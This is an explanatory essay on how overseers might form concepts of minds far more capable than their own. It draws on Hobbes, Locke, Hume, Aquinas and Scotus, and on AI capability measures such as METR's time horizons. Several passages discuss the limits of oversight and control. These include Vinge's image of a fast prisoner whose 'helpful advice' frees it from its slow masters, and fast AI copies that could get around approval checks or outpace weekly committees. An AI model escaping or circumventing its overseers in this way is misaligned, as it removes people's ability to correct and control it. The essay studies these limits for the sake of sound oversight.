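# How Overseers Can Form Concepts of Minds Far More Capable Than Their Own

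## What a concept of a more capable mind has to do

An overseer is a person or group responsible for judging, limiting or correcting what another mind does. Teachers, examiners, company boards and regulators all do this, mostly by relying on their own understanding. An examiner who marks a proof, for example, can follow the proof. This method fails with a superior mind, meaning any natural, artificial or hypothetical mind that far outperforms the overseer at most of the tasks in question. The overseer cannot check such a mind's plan by repeating the reasoning behind it, because they could not have done that reasoning themselves. They still have to form some idea of the mind, but nearly all their ideas of wanting, planning, knowing or deceiving come from dealing with other people and from looking into themselves.

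British philosophers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries faced this difficulty when they argued over what idea, if any, people can have of God, whose intellect was supposed to be infinitely greater than theirs. Since the 1960s, people who think about the future of computing have faced a similar question about machines.

### Referring and grasping

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that all ideas come from the senses. Imagination can recombine what the senses supply, so someone who has seen a man and a horse can picture a centaur, but it cannot make an idea out of nothing. Hobbes therefore held that nobody has an idea of God, because nobody has perceived him. He thought people could still think of God as the cause of the visible world, without having an image of him. In *Leviathan* (1651), he compares them to a man born blind who hears others talk of warming themselves by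 the fire and then feels its heat himself. The man can be quite sure that there is something there, which people call fire and which causes the heat, but he "cannot imagine what it is like".

The philosopher Stewart Duncan, in *Knowledge of God in Leviathan*, reads the passage as describing a separate way of thinking that works where ideas are missing. The blind man does have an idea of heat, and he uses it to think of fire as whatever produces the heat. His thought is about the fire, but it gives him no access to the fire's intrinsic features.

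In this report, referring to a thing means picking it out, for instance as the cause of some effect, while grasping it means understanding what it is like or how it works. A thinker can refer to a thing without grasping it because referring requires only some relation to it, such as feeling its effects, knowing where it is, or having learned its name from people who have met it. Such a relation can hold whatever the thing is like inside, whereas grasping the thing requires concepts that fit it. An overseer can therefore think "whatever wrote this proof" or "the system running on these machines" and be thinking about the right mind, however foreign its reasoning.

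Bare reference is also enough to start experimenting. The blind man can walk toward the fire and away from it, and learn that water puts it out. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) draw much the same distinction, between designation and interpretation, for research on the insides of language models. Researchers could in principle locate a pattern of activity in a model, alter it and measure how the model's behaviour changes, even if no human concept captures what the pattern stands for. The paper describes whether trained models contain patterns of that kind as an open empirical question.

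General knowledge can help an overseer form a little more of a concept of a more capable mind. Hobbes wrote that people understand of God "nothing of what he is, but only that he is", yet he also wrote that everything in the universe is a body, and in 1668 he added to *Leviathan* a dialogue in which one speaker reports that the book's author takes God to be a body. Duncan, who spends much of his paper on the tension between these statements, points out that someone with independent grounds for believing that all substances are bodies could conclude that God is one, while remaining unable to form any positive thought of what such a body is like. Similarly, an overseer can know that a computer needs electricity and that its signals take time to cross a room, even if nobody understands its thinking.

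### Four jobs

How well an overseer needs to understand a more capable mind depends on whether they have to recognise it, predict it, bound what it can do, or judge its work. A patient with a failing heart valve faces all four tasks on a small scale. He must choose a surgeon and then follow her advice, though he can neither perform the operation nor understand the reasoning behind it.

A patient who knows no surgery can still judge a surgeon by signs such as her licence, a referral from his own doctor, the number of valves she has replaced and how many of those patients lived. But signs can mislead. Hobbes remarked that people trust the eloquent and the flattering because eloquence is "seeming wisdom" and flattery "seeming kindness". A patient can just as easily pass over a superb surgeon who mumbles. Similarly, an overseer may credit a fluent system with depth that it lacks, or miss an ability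 that a system has never had occasion to show.

The patient can predict with some confidence that he will wake up with a working valve, based on the surgeon's record and his belief that she is trying to give him one. He cannot predict where she will cut or what she will do if a vessel tears, because that would take most of a surgeon's knowledge.

Bounding the surgeon means knowing what she cannot do, or preventing her from doing certain things. Some limits are natural, since no surgeon can repair heart muscle that died years ago. The hospital sets others by naming a single operation on the consent form, keeping an anaesthetist in the room throughout, and giving someone else the key to the drugs cupboard. But nobody can know that one of the hospital's limits will hold unless somebody has thought of the ways around it, and the surgeon may be the person best able to think of them.

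Judging her work is probably the hardest of the four for the patient. People can die after excellent surgery or recover after careless surgery, so one outcome is weak evidence of her skill. He may also wonder whether he needed the operation at all. Hobbes wrote that those who do not know the causes of things must rely on someone they "think wiser than themselves and see not why he should deceive them". The patient therefore has to judge both her ability and her motives, and he can be right about the first and badly wrong about the second. Hobbes added that people who do not properly understand the words used to them will accept errors and even nonsense on trust, because they cannot detect either.

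The patient has two advantages that the overseer of a more capable mind may lack. He can ask another surgeon, and because his surgeon is human, he already knows a good deal about how tiredness, pride or a large fee might affect her advice.

A concept can do one of these jobs well and fail at another. The blind man's concept of fire as "the something that warms" is good enough for recognising a fire close by and for predicting that another step forward will be warmer. But he can't infer from it that fire can climb a curtain and cross the ceiling, or that other people can see him by its light. It is therefore nearly useless for judging what fire can do, and he might not find this out for years, because it works well on ordinary evenings. Similarly, the patient can sensibly use "the surgeon with the best survival rate in the region" to pick out a surgeon and to predict how he will do, but it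 won't help him much in judging whether she operates only on people who need it. Her rate might be high because many of her patients were healthy to begin with.

In an extreme case from mathematics, people can judge a piece of work but do almost nothing else with it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that the formal proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. No human has read it. Mathematicians can be confident that the theorem is true. They expect the proof to contain new links between branches of mathematics, but they do not know what the links are or where to look for them. The check also does not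 help them predict what Claude will be able to prove next.

### What "far more capable" can mean

A mind, or something simpler than a mind, may be better than people at a single task. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes Nick Bostrom's examples: bats interpret sonar better than people do, calculators are better at arithmetic, and chess programs win at chess. This kind of superiority poses little difficulty for an overseer. The rules of chess, for example, limit everything a chess program can do. In this report, "superior mind" means a mind that is better than people at most tasks, which is harder for an overseer because no single set of rules covers all of those tasks.

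The remaining possibility is a mind that can do things no human could do, which Bostrom calls quality superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to his book, he distinguishes it from speed superintelligence, which does what a human does but faster, and from collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller intellects working together. A person with enough time could retrace the steps of a mind that is only faster, but might never be able to retrace those of a mind with quality superintelligence. In practice, though, a mind that is only faster can leave its overseers about as far behind, because retracing its steps could take years. Pagel reports Alpöge's estimate that a version of the Riemann proof fit for human readers would run past 250,000 pages, which would take nearly fourteen years to read at fifty pages a day.

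Two definitions have shaped the discussion of machines. The mathematician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Most writers now use the definition in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote. It defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes human beings at cognitive work "in virtually all domains of interest". Good's definition requires greater breadth, since a machine that surpassed everyone at everything except writing comic verse would fail it but could still meet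 Bostrom's. Bostrom's definition also allows for intellects that are not machines.

Both men define a more capable mind by comparison with human beings. That makes their definitions usable, since people know roughly what people can do, but it also limits what anyone can learn from them. Someone told that a mind beats every human at physics learns how its results compare with human results, but not how it does physics. People using these definitions identify such a mind by an effect they can detect, much as the blind man identifies fire by its warmth.

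Good seems to have felt this himself. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and he predicted that this would cause an explosion of intelligence. But he declined to predict how they would do it, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He also wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Overseers would then have to judge whether the machine's advice about controlling it was sound and honest, like a patient who can't consult a second surgeon.

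No public system meets Good's definition or Bostrom's, but in parts of mathematics overseers are already dealing with systems more capable than they are. Pagel lists thirteen famous open problems, mostly in mathematics, that were solved with AI's help in 2026; in the decade before, people had solved about three a year without it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into machine-checkable form in 30 hours. The same generation of models does very badly at housework. When Artificial Analysis, in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), gave leading models control of a simulated humanoid, they walked it to its goal every time and usually managed to play a tune on a toy piano, but they got only five dishes into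 the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts and no laundry into the machine. Models are also weak at judgment. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found rapid gains overall, as described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff thought none of the designs useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In August, the mathematician Timothy Gowers argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that models could not yet be better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics, because they work so fast that they would then have produced far more results. The autumn's proofs have weakened that inference without quite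 overturning it.

### Four ways of forming the concept

Two of the four ways of conceiving a superior mind have precedents in the replies of Hobbes's critics, who wanted a fuller idea of God than the blind man's idea of fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on Religion* sets these replies in context. Enlargement takes abilities found in humans and increases their degree. John Locke explained the origin of the idea of God this way, as did David Hume in one passage. Analogy applies something people understand about a known mind to the unknown one, based on a supposed likeness between them. The Irish theologian Peter Browne defended this method in 1733. Negative description, classically represented by the medieval philosopher Maimonides, is limited to what the mind is not, what it lacks and what it cannot do. Structural description sets out relations among the mind's goals, options,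 information and results, and leaves open what its thinking is like.

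## Enlarging human abilities

Enlarging human abilities is attractive mainly because it needs no unfamiliar ideas. Anyone who has memorised a telephone number has some notion of a mind that remembers a million of them, and anyone who has worked in an office can picture a colleague who finishes a week's work in a morning.

### Locke and Hume

According to Philosophy Pages' *A Guide to Locke's Essay*, Locke thought people form the idea of God by combining ideas they already have. They get the ideas of thinking, knowing and willing from noticing their own minds at work. They get the idea of infinity from numbers, since someone who can count can always add one more. Together these make the idea of a being that has every cognitive ability to an infinite degree. On this account, the idea of God differs from the idea of any other thinking thing only in that God's attributes are infinite.

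Locke noticed that infinity suits some attributes better than others. Time and space come in units that people can add up. Wisdom has no obvious units, and Locke thought people call God's wisdom infinite in a more figurative sense, by thinking of the endless number of things it deals with. His method therefore works well for conceiving of how much a greater mind knows or does, but less well for conceiving of how good its thinking is.

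Hume gave much the same account in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), where he wrote that people arrive at the idea of God by reflecting on their own minds and "augmenting, without limit, those qualities of goodness and wisdom". He offered this as evidence that the imagination can only combine, rearrange, enlarge or shrink what experience supplies, and he challenged anyone who disagreed to produce an idea with some other origin. The challenge is still a good argument for enlargement. If overseers have to build their concepts from human materials anyway, it seems better for them to state which human ability they are enlarging, and by how much.

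In the same pages, Hume limits the method to cases where there is something to enlarge. He thought that a man of mild manners could form no idea of "inveterate revenge or cruelty", and that other beings may well have senses that people cannot conceive. He allowed one odd exception, that someone who had seen every shade of blue but one could probably imagine the missing shade from its neighbours. But that shade has known neighbours on both sides, whereas a superior mind lies beyond the human range and has them on only one.

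In Section XI of the *Enquiry*, Hume raises more serious doubts through a friend who speaks for the ancient philosopher Epicurus. The friend argues that people who know a cause only by its effects should credit it with only enough power to produce them. When a ten-ounce weight rises on one side of a scale, the weight on the other side must be more than ten ounces, but nobody can conclude that it is more than a hundred. People who see some wisdom in the world and ascribe unlimited wisdom to its maker are adding the rest out of flattery. The friend adds that they tacitly put themselves in God's place and expect him to do what they would do. They may even be enlarging the wrong quality, since "what we imagine to be a superior perfection, may really be a defect".

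In Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published posthumously in 1779, the character Philo applies this doubt to goodness. Philo argues that if God's power is infinite, whatever he wills happens. People and animals are not happy, so he does not will their happiness. Philo then asks in what respect God's benevolence resembles human benevolence. Someone who enlarges power and benevolence together would falsely predict a world of happy creatures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore warns against taking the recipe in the *Enquiry* as Hume's settled view. It also cites a 1743 letter in which Hume complained that religious enthusiasts make God easier to understand by making him resemble themselves.

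Only part of this applies to machines. Hume's friend assumes a unique cause that people know from a single effect, but the overseers of an AI system can keep gathering evidence of its abilities by setting it new tasks every day and comparing it with other systems. Philo's point about benevolence still applies, because making a mind more powerful does not determine what it wants.

### Faster, more numerous, or better

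Two of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, speed and collective, are plainly enlargements. In *Human ≠ AGI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) describes the first as "like a faster human" and the second as "like a group of humans". Both descriptions start with something familiar and increase a quantity, either speed or the number of people. He describes the third form, quality superintelligence, as "does what humans can't", which doesn't identify anything to enlarge.

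Bostrom could therefore be concrete about speed. An emulated human brain running ten thousand times faster than a biological one, he wrote, could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. He could illustrate collective superintelligence with companies and scientific communities, which already solve problems that no member could solve alone, provided the work can be divided into parts. He had to explain quality by analogy instead. He compared humans with other animals, and with people who lack a particular mental faculty, and asked readers to suppose that humans in turn lack faculties that a better mind could have.

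A defender of this approach might also try to enlarge the quality of thinking by adding the gap between an average physicist and the best one to the best physicist's ability. This assumes that differences in quality lie along a line that continues past the best human, which many people dispute.

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei described powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", the best-known modern example of enlarging human abilities. He meant a model smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies that could work separately or together, each taking in information and acting at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. The image lets people who know nothing about computing ask sensible questions, such as what these geniuses would need to cure malaria, or how other countries would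 react to their arrival. It also invites people to assume, perhaps wrongly, that the copies would resemble the citizens of a real country, whose disagreements, competition for posts and worries about their children limit what the country does as a whole.

### A hundred thousand fast workers

The first two forms are appealing because people can calculate with them. Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of one skilled worker, each thinking 1,000 times as fast as the original. In a calendar day they do 100,000 × 1,000 = 100 million person-days of thinking, or about 274,000 person-years, counting every hour of the day. A human employee works perhaps 2,000 hours a year, so the daily total is closer to 1.2 million ordinary working years.

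Now suppose that the work is biology, and that a project which takes the original worker 100 days consists of 90 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting for cells to grow. At 1,000 times the speed, the thinking takes a little over two hours. The cells still take 10 days. The project is finished in 10.09 days, which is 9.9 times as fast as before. In general, if a share *w* of the original time goes on waiting and the rest speeds up by a factor *k*, then

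speed-up = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*) / *k*)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. With *w* at a tenth, the speed-up stays below 10 however large *k* becomes, and sharing the thinking among more copies does not raise that limit. Cutting *w* to a hundredth would raise the speed-up to 91. Finding out what such a workforce has to wait for is therefore more useful for estimating how fast it can move than measuring how fast it thinks.

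Amodei reached a similar figure by a less formal method. He expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, and he listed slow experiments, scarce data and human institutions among the limits that more intelligence alone cannot remove.

This calculation is still too simple. The limit of 10 applies to a single project, but 100,000 copies with 100,000 laboratories could run 100,000 projects at once, each nearly ten times as fast, and so match almost a million ordinary workers. With only one laboratory, they would spend most of their time waiting to use it. The share of time spent waiting can also change. Workers with years to plan each experiment would probably need fewer experiments, and might replace some with simulations.

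The copies would also tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors in *n* estimates have a pairwise correlation of *r*, averaging the estimates is only as accurate as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of one half, averaging the estimates of 100,000 copies is about as accurate as averaging those of two independent people. This hardly matters when the copies divide up a task, but it matters a great deal when an overseer hopes to use some of them to check the others.

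Finally, the worker would change, because each copy lives through 1,000 days, or almost three years, in every calendar day. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought that after a few thousand years a mind of fixed capacity would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". At this speed, a copy would reach that age within a few calendar years.

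A study METR published in November 2026, on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, provides some evidence about real workforces of this sort. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounts for most of the gain. Still, the gain is far smaller than one would expect from simply counting the copies and multiplying by their speed. Scarce computing power for experiments or the models' weakness at choosing what to work on could explain the difference, but the estimate alone does not separate the two. METR also found no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, so the current estimate is a poor guide to where the pace will settle.

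### Vinge's dog

To show what a much faster human mind could do, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. Ten years of the prisoner's planning would take about five minutes of the masters' time, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually offer "helpful advice" that would also set them free. He called this only "weak superhumanity", because strong superhumanity would involve more than faster thinking. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He plainly expected the answer to be no. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to what would happen.

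The obvious reply is that people, unlike dogs, can build on earlier results through language, writing and mathematics. A dog cannot write down what it learns, so its thousandth year begins roughly where its first one did. The physicists who discovered nuclear fission had much the same brains as people who lived ten thousand years earlier. Extra time evidently lets people understand much more, although that does not prove that they could eventually understand everything.

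A defender can also enlarge abilities other than speed. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, one participant pointed out that faster machines can run simulations larger and more detailed than any model a person could hold in mind, and gave the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Working memory is a promising candidate because enlarging it would remove some human weaknesses. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who lists multiplying ten-digit numbers among the things people do badly because they cannot keep enough in mind at once.

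Other human limits look more like the dog's. Yampolskiy also quotes a thought experiment by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which someone cuts a person's optic nerve and reconnects its million or so fibres in a random order. LeCun is sure that the visual part of the brain would never learn to see properly again, even in an infant, because its connections are mostly local. Neighbouring fibres would no longer carry neighbouring parts of the scene, and running the brain faster would not fix that.

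Yet the same person could approach the problem as a researcher. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so with a recording of the signals and enough patience, the person could work out which fibres belong side by side. This would recover the picture, though the person would still not see. Unlike dogs, people can sometimes get around the limits of their own wiring by calculation.

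Vinge suggested a third reply when he conceded that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind and *then* ran it fast. No dog could do the rewiring, but a fast community of human researchers could at least work on the equivalent for themselves. Bostrom similarly argued that each of his three forms could eventually build the other two. Enlargement is therefore useful for forecasting how a strongly superhuman mind might arise. It helps an overseer much less in understanding the resulting mind, which the overseer could describe only as "whatever the fast researchers built", an idea no richer than the blind man's idea of fire.

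The dog example shows that more speed is not enough for some minds, but it can't show whether the human mind is one of them.

### Human yardsticks

Enlargement also shapes how researchers measure AI. They often use a human yardstick, a measure of ability whose units come from human performance, such as a percentile or the time a person needs for a task.

The most influential measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability. For example, a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the task rather than how long the model works, and models usually finish several times faster than people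 on the tasks they complete.

To measure it, METR paid professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It took the geometric mean of the successful times as the human time of each task, and gave the same tasks to AI agents, typically six times each. It then fitted a curve for each model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula as

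log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *α* reflects the model's ability, and *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the time at which *p* equals one half. Suppose, for example, that the odds of success halve whenever the human time doubles. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours then has a one-in-three chance on a four-hour task, and its 80% horizon, where the odds are four to one, is only half an hour.

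The smooth curve hides large differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So the time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for the model. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold.

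METR cautions that its human testers lacked the background knowledge an employee has, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. It also notes that its tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that models do worse on messy work. It expects horizons to vary across fields by several orders of magnitude. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

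In November METR released an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays METR's findings that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. However, Kinniment and colleagues, in their title, call the capabilities that matter for AI research "harder to measure".

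Part of the trouble is that too few people can do the tasks. Experts estimated the human time for 29% of the tasks that Nguyen and Fithian studied, because METR had no valid measurement. The share was far higher among long tasks. In January, METR (2026) had measured times for only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had to estimate the rest. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points to another problem, that the averages include only the people who succeeded. These uncertainties make the trend considerably safer to rely on than any single figure. When ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to include them in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3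 in either direction.

The trend may also be narrower than people suppose. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's figures for AI work inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

All these problems get worse as tasks get longer, and eventually the measure stops applying, because a task that no person can finish has no human completion time. Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, and generations of mathematicians failed to prove it before Alpöge and Claude produced the proof that Pagel describes. Calling it a 167-year task would be wrong, since people working without AI never finished it and nobody knows whether another century would have been enough. ErnestScribbler notes that METR's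 data already include tasks on which every human attempt failed, and that METR used rough estimates for these. Such an estimate may be reasonable when the task looks like a longer version of one that people can do. For other tasks, it is hard to see what would make one estimate better than another.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes a different human yardstick. By its definition, an AI counts as artificial general intelligence if it can handle as wide a range of mental tasks as a well-educated adult, and do them at least as well. Its test is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from decades of test results. Ten abilities each contribute a tenth of the score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning on the spot, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual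 processing, auditory processing, and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, and both scored almost nothing for storing new long-term memories. An overseer who had only seen GPT-5 do mathematics would not have guessed that it had this weakness.

The definition only tests whether a system has reached the human level. A system that slightly exceeds a well-educated adult in all ten abilities gets 100%, and so does one that exceeds every adult who has ever lived. Extending the scale upwards does not work well, because scores such as IQ are ranks among people. An IQ of 195 corresponds to about one person in eight billion, or roughly the top scorer among everyone now alive. An IQ of 300 would correspond to one person in about 10⁴⁰, but only about 10¹¹ people have ever been born, so there is no way to establish what that score would mean.

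Psychometric tests also cover a narrower range of subject matter. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, Chollet observes that intelligence tests contain only tasks people can perform, since other tasks would be pointless in an exam for humans. As an example of what such tests miss, Yampolskiy notes that AI systems can estimate a person's age, sex and smoking habits from a photograph of the retina, a task he classes as impossible for people to learn.

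### Enlargement and the four jobs

An overseer who relies on enlargement will probably recognise a superior mind if it is good at the things people are good at, because such a mind will finish human work sooner or do more of it. But the overseer could easily miss a mind whose main strengths resemble the retina example, since it might get ordinary marks on every test anyone thought to set.

Enlargement helps more with predicting when things will happen than with predicting what will happen. If a committee meets once a week to supervise the workforce of fast copies, each copy has 19 years to think between meetings. Without knowing anything about the copies' plans, the committee can conclude that a safeguard is useless if it depends on someone noticing a problem by the next meeting. But it cannot work out which plan the copies will choose, just as it could not for a human team with that much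 time.

Enlarging human abilities mostly gives minimums for what a superior mind can do. If a team of skilled people can get past a lock in a year, the overseer should assume that the system can too, so hiring such a team is a sensible way to test the lock. But the team's failure proves little, for the same reason that Hume's scale cannot show how heavy the other weight is. The one firm maximum in the biology example came from the cells' growth rate, which does not depend on who is doing the research. Overseers can create such limits on purpose. If a project needs human approvals to continue, and these take up a tenth of its original length, it can never run more than ten times as fast, provided that the copies have no way around the approvals.

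If a mind differs from a human one only in speed, overseers could check its work by following a few steps chosen at random, as an examiner does, even if they had no time to follow them all. They would still have to judge its motives, which its speed doesn't reveal. A patient who learns that his surgeon thinks a thousand times faster than her colleagues still doesn't know why she recommended the operation. Picturing the mind as an enlarged person can also mislead overseers, because they may assume it has a person's conscience or ambition without evidence of either.

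## Reasoning by analogy from minds we know

Bostrom's comparison of humans with other animals lets readers form a concept of a superior mind by analogy. Such a concept can go beyond a scaled-up human ability, because the known mind in the analogy need not be human. However, its accuracy depends on how closely the known mind resembles the superior one.

### How an analogy works

An argument by analogy starts from features that two things share and concludes that they share another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Thomas Reid. In 1785, he noted that, like Earth, the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they have living creatures too.

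In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out arguments like this in two columns, one for the familiar thing and one for the unfamiliar thing, with matching features side by side. She called the likenesses across the columns horizontal relations and the connections within a column, such as cause and effect, vertical relations. Reid had plenty of horizontal relations but no vertical one, because he did not know which of the Earth's features make life possible. More likenesses would not have helped much unless they had something to do with life.

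Hesse divides features into three groups, using names from John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy consists of the known likenesses and the negative analogy of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the familiar thing that the unfamiliar thing may or may not share. Any new conclusion has to come from the neutral analogy. In 1934, for example, the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds that chemically resembled morphine when he noticed that one of them made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine had been known to do. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and eventually on people showed that it did. The analogy gave him a good reason to test his guess but was not enough to confirm it.

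Many analogies between minds take the form "A is to B as C is to D." In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. For example, a captain is to a ship as a head teacher is to a school, though a ship doesn't resemble a school. Analogies are useful for thinking about a superior mind because people can describe how it relates to them without knowing what it is like.

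In arithmetic, three terms of a proportion are enough to find the fourth. If *x* is to 5 as 6 is to 3, then *x* is 10. Immanuel Kant pointed out in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that analogies in philosophy supply only a relation to the missing term, not the term itself. Someone who hears that a system is to humans as humans are to chimpanzees learns something about how the system compares with humans, but "far cleverer than" is a much looser relation than "twice".

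### What "wise" means when the mind is not human

Medieval theologians argued about what an ordinary word means when people apply it to a mind utterly unlike their own. Thomas Aquinas addressed the question in the thirteenth century in *The Names of God*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*. A word applied to two things is univocal if it has the same sense both times, and equivocal if the senses are unrelated, like the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money. Aquinas held that "wise" is neither univocal nor equivocal when applied to God and to a human being.

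He thought the word "wise" could not be univocal because a man's wisdom is one quality among others, distinct from his power and his existence, while in God these are all one. The word more or less captures wisdom in a man, but God's wisdom goes beyond what the word means. He also thought the word could not be equivocal, because then any argument from the created world to God would rely on a word that changed meaning partway through, and nobody could learn anything about God that way.

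Aquinas's example of a middle course was the word "healthy". People call an animal healthy, but they also call a medicine healthy because it causes the animal's health, and urine healthy because it is a sign of it. The senses differ, but they all refer to the animal's health. Similarly, Aquinas thought, human wisdom is an effect of God's wisdom and imperfectly resembles it. He treated metaphors separately. In his view, calling God a lion means only that God acts as powerfully in his works as a lion does in its own, an analogy with four terms, whereas calling God good means that God really has what people call goodness, in a higher form.

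Aquinas could count on some resemblance between humans and God because he believed that God had made human beings. Nothing guarantees that a superior mind will resemble ours. Language models learned from what people wrote, so humans shaped them rather than the reverse, which is some reason to expect human words to fit them. But the words might fit in the wrong sense. A thoughtful essay is normally a sign of thought in its writer, much as healthy urine is a sign of health in an animal. If a model produces the essay, calling the text thoughtful leaves open whether the model thinks.

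The Franciscan John Duns Scotus (d. 1308) argued that analogy could not do what its defenders wanted unless the two uses of a word shared a core meaning. He was replying to Henry of Ghent, but the objection also applies to Aquinas. Part of his definition of a univocal concept, in Allan Wolter's translation (*Philosophical Writings*, 1963), is that it has enough unity to serve as the middle term of a syllogism, the term that links the two premises. Suppose someone argues that whatever is wise foresees the results of its choices, that God is wise, and that God therefore foresees the results of his choices. If "wise" changes its meaning between the two premises, the conclusion does not follow.

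Scotus gave several arguments that people have such shared concepts. One is that a person can be certain of one thing about God and unsure of another. Some early philosophers said that the first principle of everything was fire, and others said it was water. Someone who heard them disagree could be sure that the first principle was a being without knowing whether it was created or uncreated. The concept of a being must therefore be distinct from both alternatives and compatible with either. Another argument starts from Aquinas's view that people get all their concepts from created things. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Duns Scotus* explains the challenge, it is then hard to see where a separate, merely analogous concept of God's wisdom could have come from.

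Scotus also described how people reason about God. They take a notion such as wisdom, remove the imperfections it has in creatures, and ascribe what is left to God in the highest degree. If nothing in the notion stayed the same, he wrote, they would have no more reason to conclude that God is wise than that God is a stone. This is essentially the enlargement that Locke and Hume later described, so his argument implies that enlargement also requires part of the notion's meaning to stay the same.

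The two positions are closer than they look. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scotus*, Scotus's claim was about concepts, not things. He agreed that God and creatures have no real feature in common, and took the shared concepts to be vague abstractions. Late in his career he wrote that, for the question he was then discussing, it did not matter whether "being" was univocal or analogical, as long as it was somehow common to God and creatures.

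Aquinas's own example suggests that Scotus was right about arguments. Healthy animals can run, but it doesn't follow that a healthy medicine can run. It does follow that the medicine is likely to improve an animal's health, because that is what "healthy" means when applied to medicines. So a word with related senses can support a conclusion only if someone states how the senses are related, in words that keep one meaning throughout the argument. The same goes for saying that an AI system "plans". If for both people and AI systems "plans" means choosing actions for their expected results, an overseer can infer that the system may look for another route when someone blocks the first, but not that it will get impatient.

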